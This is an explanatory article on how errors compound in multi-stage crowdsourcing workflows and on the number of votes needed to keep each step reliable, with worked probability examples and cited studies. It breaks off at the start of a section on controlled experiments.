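# How errors compound in multi-stage crowd workflows, and what it costs to keep each step reliable

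## Multi-stage crowd workflows and how their errors combine

In a multi-stage crowd workflow, a requester (the person or firm that wants the result) divides a large task into small pieces, has many online workers do one piece each, and pays for each piece separately. One worker's output becomes material for another worker's piece. The workers mostly don't know the requester or each other, and some of their work is wrong. An early error can spoil the later work that builds on it, so the final result depends on how often workers make errors and how often someone corrects them at a later stage.

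For years the usual place to buy such work was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters posted small jobs and workers picked the ones they wanted. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, list audio transcription, language translation, calorie counting and guiding blind people through unfamiliar places among the larger tasks that requesters assembled from small jobs. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information.) Pay was low. For *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Little, Chilton and colleagues paid workers 2 cents to write a description of a photograph. Each description took 211 seconds on average, so workers earned about 34 cents an hour. They also earned 1 cent for voting between two descriptions and 5 cents for trying to decipher a passage of blurred text.

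Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its closure notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The trade continues at Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, which now recruit workers to train AI models, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

### Why requesters cut tasks into steps

Dividing a task into stages creates new ways to fail, so it needs a good reason. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on chains of calls to large language models (LLMs). Crowd workflows use small pieces largely because of workers' limits. People do badly with long, complicated instructions because they tend to concentrate on the beginning or end of a text, and workers paid by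 the piece have a reason to do the minimum that will be accepted. Small pieces are easier to finish, check and correct, and since many people can work at once, the result often arrives sooner than one person could deliver it. However, workflows often cost more than simpler approaches (though often less than hiring a professional), the parts may not fit together, and errors can cascade.

A *workflow* is a task divided into steps that different workers do, with some steps using the outputs of others as inputs. A *step* is one unit of work with one output, and a *stage* is a group of steps of the same kind. Dai and colleagues use "workflow" slightly more broadly, to include asking several workers whether a picture contains a lion, even though no worker receives another's output.

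In an invented example, a requester has 1,000 old newspaper articles and wants to know what year a certain bridge closed to lorries. Twenty of the articles are relevant. The selection stage has 1,000 steps, and in each one a worker reads one article and marks it relevant or irrelevant. In each step of the extraction stage, another worker takes one article marked relevant and copies out any information about the bridge, with the date. The conclusion stage has a single step, in which one last worker reads the extracts and names the year.

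Medical researchers follow much the same steps when they write a systematic review, which gathers and combines all the trials of a treatment. They use trained people and put a lot of extra work into avoiding errors. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026) had two people independently screen every title and abstract, two screen each remaining full text, and two extract the data. Disagreements were settled by discussion or by a third person.

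### Parallel answers, repeated improvement and chains

*Redundancy* means giving the same step to several workers and combining their answers, usually by vote. For example, a requester who doesn't trust a single reader with an article can hire several and keep them from seeing one another's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues distinguish redundancy from division of labour, where five workers might label one image each to get five images done sooner. If all five label the same image instead, the other four can outvote a single bad label, but the image costs five times as much.

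Workers can also take turns on one answer, each improving the previous worker's version. In their photograph experiment, Little and colleagues had five workers vote between turns on whether the old or the new description was better, and only the winner went forward. Such a vote is a form of *verification*, which means giving a finished output to other workers to accept, reject or repair. Six rounds of writing cost 12 cents per image, and five comparisons with five votes each cost 25 cents, so the checking cost about twice as much as the writing.

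Little and colleagues compared workers who took turns improving a text with workers who worked in parallel and saw nobody else's text, using the same number of writing jobs and comparisons for each. Over 30 images, the descriptions written in turns got an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.4 for the winners among those written in parallel. The descriptions written in turns were also longer, and length alone is enough to explain the gap. When the job was to invent company names, workers who saw earlier suggestions did slightly better on average (6.4 against 6.2), but for four of the six companies the top-rated name came from someone working alone. With blurred text, where each word has one right reading, the difference was not statistically significant (65% of words right with turns, 62% without), and poor early guesses sometimes misled later workers. Taking turns seems to help most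 when later workers can simply add to what is already there.

In a chain of different stages, the later worker has a different job. The extractor in the bridge example uses the selector's decision but isn't asked to judge it, so the extractor corrects the selector's mistakes only incidentally, unless the requester pays for correction separately. In practice, requesters mix all of these arrangements, for instance by using two parallel selectors for each article and a vote on the final answer. In the survey by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one crowd paper used only a plain sequence, compared with nine LLM papers.

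### When every step must be right

Start with the harshest assumption, that every step has to be right and nobody ever repairs anything. Let $e$ be the *step error rate*, the chance that a single worker's output at a step is wrong when its input is right. One step then succeeds with probability $1-e$, two in a row with probability $(1-e)(1-e)$, and $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n.$$

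With an error rate of $e = 0.05$ per step, a chain of three steps gives the right result 86% of the time, and a chain of ten does so 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Even if workers make an error in only one step in a hundred, a chain of 100 steps gives the right result just 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). This rise in the chance of a wrong final result as a workflow gains dependent steps is called *error compounding*.

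When $e$ is small, $(1-e)^n$ is very close to $\exp(-ne)$, so the chance of success depends almost entirely on $ne$, the expected number of errors. A workflow with ten times as many steps therefore needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to be equally reliable. For a 95% chance of success, each step can fail about 0.5% of the time in a ten-step workflow and about 0.05% of the time in a hundred-step one.

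The usual statement of the rule is that errors must be independent. Since $e$ already assumes a right input, the requirement is a bit narrower than that: the fact that all the steps so far went right must not change the odds at the next one. (It often does, as the next section but one of the arithmetic shows.)

The same rule appears in data on AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks about as well as a more complicated curve does. Ord suggests that this is because tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25%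 chance of completing a task twice as long.

Ord's model implies that, under a constant failure rate, an hour of work done in one piece has the same chance of success as six ten-minute pieces in a row. If that carries over to crowd workers, splitting a task neither creates nor removes the compounding of errors, because errors already compound within one person's hour of work. Splitting helps if people make fewer errors per minute on small pieces, or if it lets somebody check the work between them.

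### Questions that branch

In the bridge example the work narrows to a single answer. It can also fan out first. Suppose a question splits into $b$ sub-questions, each of those into $b$ more, and so on down to depth $d$. Counting the original question, the tree contains

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

questions. Three branches and a depth of four make 121. If every question needs one right answer, and workers get 99% of them right, the whole tree comes out right about 30% of the time. Ten branches and a depth of three make 1,111 questions, and the chance falls to roughly 1 in 70,000. To get that larger tree right nine times out of ten, each answer could fail only about once in 10,500 attempts. (If splitting a question and combining its sub-answers are separate steps, the count rises by one for every question that has sub-questions, which adds 40 steps to the smaller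 tree.)

The shape of a tree also affects how easily errors can be caught. In a tree with depth $d$ and branching factor $b$, the number of places where an error can start grows like $b^d$. A wrong answer at the bottom passes through only $d$ combining steps before reaching the top, and each step is one chance to catch it.

### When some questions are harder than others

Real steps have different error rates. If half of a requester's questions are so easy that nobody gets a step wrong, and workers err at 10% of steps on the other half, the average error rate is still 5%. But over ten steps, 67% of the questions come out right, while the product rule with the average rate gives 60%. Over fifty steps, the figures are 50% and 8%.

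Most of the hard questions have already failed by the eleventh step, so those still right are mainly easy ones. The error rate therefore falls from 5% at the first step to 2.6% of the still-correct questions at the eleventh, although no worker has improved or repaired an earlier error. A plot of success against workflow length would look as though the workers had improved.

This makes it hard to infer repair from a curve. Ord noticed that people's success on the engineering tasks fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. It was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours, where a constant rate would give 6%. This might be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier failed subtasks or, as Ord also pointed out, because the graph mixes people of different ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that by 2026 Ord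 had given up the constant rate for agents too, and had concluded that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

Zhao objects that curves of this kind can't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates would produce exactly the S-shaped curve that researchers usually fit, provided the curve is shallow enough. Failure rates that *rise* within each task could also produce it. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these explanations by showing how much of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao applied this to runs published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For five leading models in version 1.0 of the data, the result counts against a constant or falling average rate, while in version 1.1 it depends on the source of the human task times. The analysis rests on assumptions that the data can't verify, so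 it remains open whether the rate rises, falls or stays constant. For crowd workflows, though, it seems clear that a long chain beating the product rule is not by itself evidence that anyone is fixing mistakes.

Workers can also make a *shared error*, a mistake that many of them make on the same item, so that voting does not remove it. A badly printed date in one of the bridge articles would cause one, and so might a tool that many workers use. The Next Web cites a 2023 Swiss study which estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models for their jobs. If several voters on an item paste in answers from the same model, the vote contains fewer independent opinions than the requester is paying for. The number of votes a step needs depends heavily on how common shared errors are.

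### When later workers repair errors

The product rule treats every error as permanent, which is too pessimistic for many workflows because a later worker may notice the error. A *cure* is the correction or removal of an earlier error at a later step. An *inherited error* is a wrong or missing item that a worker receives from an earlier step and passes on.

Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong after some step. At the next step, workers cure a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones, which leaves $w(1-c)$. They also spoil a fraction $a$ of the right ones, which adds $(1-w)a$. The new wrong share is

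$$w' = w(1-c) + (1-w)a.$$

It stops changing when the answers that workers spoil balance the answers that they cure, that is, when $(1-w)a = wc$. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w^* = \frac{a}{a+c}.$$

With a new-error rate of $a = 0.05$ and a cure rate of $c = 0.2$, the share of wrong answers settles at $0.05/0.25 = 20\%$. Without cures it would approach 100%. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from the settling level by $1-a-c$, here 0.75, so most of the change happens within ten steps. The table gives the share of wrong answers when $a = 0.05$ and the first input is right.

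| Steps | No cures | Cure rate 0.05 | Cure rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

Correcting errors from earlier steps makes little difference in a three-step workflow, but in a fifty-step workflow it matters more than almost anything else. Even a low correction rate of one in twenty halves the final error in the longer workflow.

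The settling point depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $c$. Either halving the rate of new errors or doubling the rate of cures brings 20% down to 11%, so a requester should buy whichever is cheaper. As long as $a + c$ is below one, the wrong share after any step is at least $a$, because the last worker can spoil a good answer and nobody checks it afterwards. Adding more checkers of the same quality doesn't bring the share below $a$.

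There is decent evidence for this recurrence in language models that repeatedly answer the same question with their own previous answer in view. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived it for this setting in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured how often a model kept a right answer ($1-a$) and how often it corrected a wrong one ($c$). From a single round of self-correction they predicted accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely followed the measured curves across eight models and eight sets of test questions. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the models still ended up at the same final value, as the formula implies. But one model revising one answer is the counterpart of workers taking turns, and a chain of different stages gives much less reason to expect the same $a$ and $c$ at every step. Yang and colleagues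 left tasks with multi-step reasoning to later work. The cure rates of human workers would also have to be measured by experiment.

The weakest assumption is probably that every error is equally curable. Suppose that one new error in ten cannot be repaired, while workers still cure the rest at a rate of 0.2. This hardly changes the results over the first few steps, but the incurable errors accumulate. After a hundred steps they alone have spoiled about a third of the answers, and eventually they spoil all of them. The long-run result therefore depends on errors with a cure rate near zero, even if they are rare.

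### Dropped items and false items

Selectors are an obvious source of such errors in crowd chains. The selector in the bridge example can let through an article about another bridge or throw out an article about the right one.

Later workers read any irrelevant article that was kept by mistake, so each step is another chance to catch the error. The extractor may see that the article concerns another bridge and write "nothing relevant". If the extractor misses this, the person at the conclusion stage may still notice that one extract mentions a different river. Workers almost never catch the loss of a relevant article, however careful they are, because they receive 19 articles instead of 20 and have no sign that one is missing. The only way to recover it is to search again outside the chain.

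The harm from dropping an article depends on the question. Losing one of several articles that report the closure does not change the answer. But if the missing article is the only one to mention that the bridge reopened a year later, the final answer is wrong even though every extract behind it is accurate.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which a crowd screened literature for medical reviews. A single screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies on average, and a pair missed 2.5%. If either member of a pair could save a study, and the two missed studies independently, a pair would miss only about 1.8%. The difference between 1.8% and 2.5% is within the trial's margin of error, but it's in the direction one would expect if some abstracts mislead everybody.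 In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, another crowd did about as well as the pairs, wrongly rejecting 4 of the 109 studies that belonged in the reviews (3.7%).

Affengruber and colleagues found very little research on recovering studies that screeners had wrongly excluded. In one orthopaedic review, pairs of screeners had excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications, all because of uninformative titles and abstracts. The reviewers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies they had kept. Writing to key authors and tracing later citations recovered none. Affengruber and colleagues rated this single case at high risk of bias, and none of the research they found measured whether recovered studies changed a review's conclusions. The case does fit the argument above, because recovering the publications took a new search,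 and more care with the remaining studies would not have recovered them. Kennett and colleagues took a similar precaution by checking the reference lists of earlier reviews by hand.

It makes sense to select leniently, because a wrongly rejected article is much harder to recover than a wrongly accepted one is to catch later. If selectors in the bridge example err 5% of the time in either direction, one selector per article would on average lose 1 of the 20 relevant articles and let through 49 of the 980 irrelevant ones, so 68 articles would go on to extraction. If the requester instead hires two selectors per article and keeps anything that either marks relevant, the expected loss falls to 0.05 relevant articles, while the number of irrelevant ones let through rises to about 96. If extractors recognise 95% of those as irrelevant, about 5 false extracts reach the last worker. The second selector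 adds 1,000 selection steps and nearly 50 extractions, which roughly doubles the cost of the whole workflow.

### Amplification

*Amplification*, a proposal from AI safety research, also uses trees of questions. It answers a hard question by having many copies of a weaker answerer solve its sub-questions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person picks the sub-questions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the sub-answers. The model then learns to reproduce the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. If all goes well, the model comes to approximate an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person. Such a team gives exponentially many sub-answers, and a wrong one near the bottom can reach the top unless a later step corrects it. With 1,111 sub-answers, as in the larger tree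 above, 99% reliability at each step is far too low if all of them have to be right.

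## Theory: how many votes a reliable step needs

Suppose a requester gives one step to three workers and accepts whichever answer at least two of them give. Each worker errs with probability $e$, independently of the others, and in the worst case everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer. The vote then fails if exactly two workers err, which has probability $3e^2(1-e)$, or if all three do, which has probability $e^3$. The chance of a wrong result is

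$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

A majority vote of three workers cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%. Voting this way at every step of a ten-step chain raises the chance of a correct result from 60% to 93%. Voting removes a larger share of errors when workers are careful. For the same tripled price, it cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03%, but a 30% error rate only to 22%.

Whether three votes per step are enough depends on the length of the chain. If workers err 1% of the time, three-way voting gets every step right 97% of the time in a hundred-step chain, but only 74% of the time in a thousand-step chain.

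### Why longer chains need more votes at every step

Let $\delta$ be the chance of failure that the requester will accept for the whole workflow. By the product rule, holding each of the $n$ steps to an error rate of $\delta/n$ is enough. For a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps, each step can give a wrong result about once in 20,000 times.

A single worker is right with probability $p = 1-e$. Adding two workers to a large panel multiplies its error by roughly $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.84 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.36 at $p = 0.9$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 26 extra votes at $p = 0.7$ and four or five at $p = 0.9$, however reliable the panel already was. To be as reliable overall, a workflow ten times as long needs a tenth of the error at each step, so each tenfold increase in length adds the same number of votes to every step. For a workflow of $n$ steps, votes per step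 grow with $\log n$ and total votes grow with $n \log n$.

This growth is slow, but the number of votes needed can be large from the start. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a panel needs 87 members for its majority to be wrong less than once in 20,000 decisions.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

If the first 20 members of that panel all agree, the requester has little reason to pay the other 67. It is cheaper to collect votes one at a time and stop when one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this rule from sequential testing, a branch of statistics about when to stop collecting evidence. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they analysed the rule and used it in a run of over a million steps with language models.

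The rule's reliability follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a mirror sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, and the mirror sequence has $k$ more wrong ones, so the mirror sequence is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. This is true of every such pair, and the voting ends sooner or later on one side or the other, so

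$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If every worker has the same accuracy, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on the winning answer's lead. A vote of 12 to 0 is therefore as strong as a vote of 40 to 28.

The cost is just as easy to work out. Each vote moves the right answer one ahead with probability $p$ and one back with probability $1-p$, so on average its lead grows by $2p-1$ per vote. Reaching a lead of $k$ takes about

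$$\frac{k}{2p-1}$$

votes. (The exact average is slightly lower, because the voting occasionally ends with the wrong answer ahead.) To hold each step's error to $\delta/n$, the requester needs a lead of about $\ln(n/\delta)/\ln(p/(1-p))$, rounded up to a whole number.

The table gives the average number of votes each step needs for a 95% chance that every step is right, with the required lead in brackets.

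| Worker accuracy | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64 ($k=13$) | 125 ($k=25$) | 210 ($k=42$) |
| 70% | 17 ($k=7$) | 30 ($k=12$) | 50 ($k=20$) |
| 90% | 3.7 ($k=3$) | 6.3 ($k=5$) | 10 ($k=8$) |
| 99% | 2.0 ($k=2$) | 3.1 ($k=3$) | 4.1 ($k=4$) |

Worker accuracy affects the number of votes a step needs far more than chain length does. With workers who are right 70% of the time, going from ten steps to a thousand raises the number from 17 to 30. With 90% workers, the thousand-step chain needs only about 6 votes per step, and even a million-step chain needs fewer per step than 70% workers need on a ten-step one. The number of votes grows only with the logarithm of chain length, while accuracy affects both the lead required and how quickly votes build it. For workers only a little better than a coin flip, halving their advantage over 50% roughly quadruples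 the votes needed.

At the 1 cent per vote that Little and colleagues paid, the thousand-step chain would cost $300 with workers who are 70% accurate and about $63 with workers who are 90% accurate. The requester could pay the more accurate workers nearly five times as much per vote without spending more overall. Dividing money among stages that differ in price and accuracy is a separate problem, which comes up in the field trials below.

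Compared with a fixed panel, the lead rule cuts the votes needed from 87 to 30 at 70% accuracy, from 15 to about 6 at 90%, and from 5 to about 3 at 99%. As the permitted error shrinks, the saving approaches a factor between two and four, depending on accuracy. The disadvantage is delay. The requester can order the first $k$ votes at once, since no answer can win with fewer, but may then have to wait for more before the next step can start.

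The formulas assume that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. If wrong votes scatter over many answers, the right one can win even when fewer than half the workers choose it. Meyerson and colleagues informally state the condition that workers must be likely to produce the right answer, and must not be more likely to produce any particular wrong one.

Voting after each step, rather than at the end, also keeps the cost down. Suppose each worker instead does $m$ steps in a row and the requester compares the finished sequences, which agree only if they match at every step. In the model Meyerson and colleagues used, this multiplies the cost by about $1/p^{m-1}$. With workers who get each step right 90% of the time, bundling ten steps costs about 2.6 times as much as voting on each one, and bundling a hundred costs about 34,000 times as much. The model favors bundling, since it counts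 only wrong sequences with a single particular mistake as rivals to the right one.

### Voters who also make mistakes

Software can count votes perfectly when the answers are years or labels, but when they are paragraphs, a person has to judge which of them agree, and that person makes mistakes too. John von Neumann studied the same problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1952), for machines whose parts all fail at random, including the parts that take the vote.

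Let $v$ be the chance that the voter reports the opposite of the true majority. If the three inputs are each wrong with probability $e$, the output is wrong with probability

$$v + (1-2v)(3e^2-2e^3).$$

This can be repeated, with three independent copies of each round's output as the next round's inputs. If $v$ is below 1/6, the error settles a little above $v$, at about $v + 3v^2$ when $v$ is small. For example, voters who fail 8% of the time leave an error of roughly 10%. If $v$ is 1/6 or more, each round makes the results worse, until they are no better than coin flips.

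The figure of 1/6 comes from the case where inputs are only slightly better than chance, right with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ for small $x$. A perfect majority of three increases the advantage $x$ to about $1.5x$, and the voter's own mistakes then multiply it by $1-2v$. The advantage grows only if $1.5(1-2v)$ is above 1, which means $v < 1/6$.

Von Neumann had shown that his own method fails at that point, which left open whether a better one might succeed. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller settled this in 1991 for tree-shaped computations, where each intermediate result feeds only one later part. With three-input parts, reliable computation is possible when each part's error rate is below 1/6 and impossible at 1/6 or above, whatever the design. Evans and Schulman extended the result to parts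 with any odd number of inputs. The limit is 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. A workflow can therefore tolerate a higher error rate from a person who compares five answers than from one who compares three, though the extra reading presumably leads to more mistakes.

Von Neumann's construction for arbitrary machines needed much better parts, with a failure rate below 0.73%. An ordinary part may take its inputs from three different calculations, so their errors add up rather than being outvoted, and the next vote has to bring the error rate back down. Each additional layer also tripled the equipment. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many parts, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

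His second design carried every signal on a bundle of parallel lines and cleaned up the bundle after each operation. To size the bundles, he divided the permitted failure rate by the number of operations, which is the $\delta/n$ rule again. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion operations. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

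Most of that redundancy is needed because von Neumann's machine has no trustworthy counter. With one, parts that fail 0.5% of the time would meet the same target with a lead of six votes. A requester whose software can compare answers exactly therefore needs far less redundancy. The logarithm is harder to remove, because Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that networks of unreliable parts need a logarithmic factor of redundancy for at least some calculations.

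### Tasks that avoid the logarithm

A requester who needs all $n$ answers right has to pay for $n \log n$ votes, but some tasks need fewer. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how many unreliable answers various tasks require when each question may depend on earlier answers. Any procedure that takes $d$ questions with perfect answers takes at most on the order of $d \log(d/\delta)$ with unreliable ones, since the requester can repeat each question and take the majority. They proved that this extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable for merging two sorted lists and for parity, which means deciding whether the number of "yes" items is even, so that one misjudged item reverses the answer. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* shows that the parity result holds on average over the possible inputs as well as in the worst case.

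The logarithm disappears if the question is whether *any* item is a "yes". Suppose the requester in the bridge example only wants to know whether any of the 1,000 articles mentions the bridge, and workers judge an article correctly 95% of the time. The requester can drop an article as soon as "no" leads by two, and report a mention only if "yes" leads by four on some article. If no article mentions the bridge, about 90% of them drop out after two votes and most of the rest after four. The whole search then takes about 2,200 votes for better than 99% reliability, compared with about 4,400 to judge every article correctly with the same reliability. The lead for "no" can be smaller because a false "no" matters only on an article that does mention the bridge, whereas a false "yes" can arise on any of the 1,000. On a longer list, only the lead for "yes" has to grow, and few articles get that far.

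Finding the best of $n$ items works in a similar way. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament with one comparison per pair in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Later rounds have more comparisons per pair but far fewer pairs, so the total stays below three comparisons per item however many items there are. The chance of losing the best item stays below a fixed multiple of the error rate of a single comparison. The requester can make that chance as low as they like by repeating every comparison a fixed number of times.

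Their method for searching a sorted list is closer to a chain of steps. Finding a name's place among a million takes about 20 halvings, and with perfect answers each halving takes one comparison. With unreliable answers, the searcher first checks at every stage that the name lies in the current part of the list, and goes back one stage if the check fails. A wrong turn adds a few extra moves, but the search can recover as long as each move goes in the right direction clearly more than half the time. The number of comparisons per halving therefore doesn't grow with the length of the list.

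The check gives every stage a high cure rate, so no stage has to be nearly perfect when it is first done. This is a strong reason to design steps so that later workers can notice earlier mistakes. However, the check doesn't help with dropped articles, because they leave the next worker nothing to check.

*A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) gives a partial test of whether the logarithm is avoidable for yes-or-no questions in general. The test uses total influence, which is the average, over all possible inputs, of the number of items whose reversal would by itself change the final answer. For parity this is $n$, because every item always matters. For the "any" question it is tiny, because most possible inputs contain many "yes" items and reversing one of them changes nothing. Gu and colleagues proved that a question with total influence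 $I$ always takes at least a constant times $I \log I$ unreliable answers. A requester therefore needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ answers when a fixed share of all items matters in the average case. Low total influence doesn't guarantee that the logarithm is avoidable, because some questions with low total influence need many answers for other reasons.

An earlier paper by the same researchers implies that for some tasks the lead rule is about as cheap as any method can be. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, found how many unreliable answers it takes to count the "yes" items in a long list. When a fixed share of the items are "yes", the number is close to

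$$\frac{n\ln(n/\delta)}{(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The lead rule also needs this many votes, apart from rounding and smaller terms, when the requester applies it to each item separately. Someone who wants to count the relevant articles, when a good share of them are relevant, can do no better in the long run than judge each article in turn.

These savings depend on follow-up questions. According to Gu and colleagues, Reischuk and Schmeltz proved in 1991 that a requester who fixes every question in advance needs the extra logarithmic factor of votes even for the "any" question.

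### Spreading tasks over workers of unknown quality

Fixing everything in advance is often more convenient, because a whole stage can then go out to the crowd at once. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how cheaply this can be done when workers differ. Each worker in their model has a personal accuracy $p_j$, the same on every task. The requester doesn't know it, can't choose the worker, and won't meet the same worker again. The quality of the crowd is

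$$q = \text{the average of } (2p_j-1)^2,$$

which is 1 if everybody is always right and 0 if everybody guesses. A crowd where 30% of workers are always right and the rest toss a coin has $q = 0.3$. If everyone is right 70% of the time, $q = 0.16$.

Karger and colleagues' method randomly assigns each yes-or-no task to several workers and gives each worker several tasks. Software then puts more weight on workers whose answers fit the current verdicts on their other tasks, recalculates the verdicts, and repeats. To keep the average error at $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $(1/q)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers per task. Karger and colleagues proved that for the least favourable mix of workers with a given $q$, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Simple majority voting can need on the order of $1/q^2$ instead of $1/q$.

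The difference comes from information about who is guessing. In the crowd with 30% perfect workers, a randomly chosen answer is right 65% of the time, and a majority panel needs about 160 answers to err less than once in 20,000 times. If the requester knew who was guessing, 26 answers would be enough, because the verdict could be wrong only if all 26 workers were guessing. The weighting method recovers part of that knowledge from the pattern of agreement among workers. It is less clear from the proofs how much of the gap this closes in practice, because the number of answers they show to be sufficient is more than 60 times the number they show to be necessary.

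Karger and colleagues got less impressive results with a real crowd, but they still favoured weighting. They had 28 workers on Mechanical Turk answer 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third, and estimated $q$ at about 0.175. The weighted method started to beat majority voting at around eight answers per question, compared with a theoretical prediction of about five. With fewer answers, there is too little overlap between workers to learn who is reliable.

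Karger and colleagues also found that choosing tasks adaptively, based on the answers so far, brings no significant gain in the worst case. Their result ignores constant factors, so it is consistent with the lead rule's threefold saving, from 87 votes to 30. Adaptive choice can save much more with particular crowds. In the crowd with 30% perfect workers, the requester could give a large group of tasks to one new worker after another until two of them agreed on every task. Guessers would almost never agree on so many tasks, so about seven answers per task would be enough.

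For multi-stage workflows the allocation method has two limits. It needs all the tasks to exist at the start, so it suits the 1,000 selection steps of the bridge example but not a chain in which each step waits for the one before. And the formal guarantee covers only batches large enough that the requester should still expect some errors, so it promises few mistakes rather than none. (Simulations with 1,000 tasks suggested that the method works on smaller batches than the proof requires.)

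### Hard items and shared errors

All these calculations assume that votes are independent and that workers are more likely to be right than wrong on every item. Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to give every part the same constant failure rate, but he did not attempt the general case. The methods of Feige and colleagues allow the error rate to vary from one answer to the next, provided it never exceeds a known limit below 50%.

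However, a few hard steps can more than double the number of votes needed. Take the thousand-step chain with 70% workers and a lead of 12, which succeeds 96% of the time. If workers are right only 55% of the time on ten of the steps, their average accuracy hardly changes, but the chain's chance of success drops to 41%. Raising the lead to 27 brings it back above 95%, but the requester then has to buy about 70 votes per step instead of 30.

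Shared errors are worse, because extra votes only make the wrong result more certain. Let $s$ be the share of items that mislead most workers. When every step has to be right and nobody repairs errors later, the chance of success has a ceiling of

$$(1-s)^n.$$

If even 0.1% of items are like this, a thousand-step chain succeeds at most $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ of the time, however many votes the requester buys. A ten-step chain can still succeed up to 99% of the time, so a requester who runs only short workflows might not notice the problem.

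A requester also can't tell from the tally when most workers are wrong. An item that 70% of workers get wrong takes 30 votes on average to settle, the same as an item that 70% get right, and both end with a lead of 12. Items that divide workers evenly are easier to spot because they take 144 votes on average to reach that lead. A requester could cap the number of votes and send items that reach the cap to an expert.

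To have a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps, the requester would need fewer than about one misleading item in 20,000, even if voting removed every other error. To show by direct test that a crowd meets that standard, the requester would have to give it about 60,000 items with known answers and find that none misled most of the workers.

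## Controlled experiments: what happens when workers receive other workers' mistakes

How often a worker gets a step wrong depends on how much of the task they can see and on what earlier workers passed to them. Experimenters can give people a whole task or a small slice of it, and they can replace earlier workers' output with a correct version to measure how much better later workers do.

### Small pieces with no handover

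*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people make fewer errors when a task is split into small pieces. Of the 110 participants, 42 added up receipts with ten prices, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, and 40 transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook. Each participant did their type of task both whole and in pieces. In the split versions, people adding receipts saw one price at a time and typed a new running total, those sorting compared two lines at a time, and those transcribing heard the audio in five short clips.

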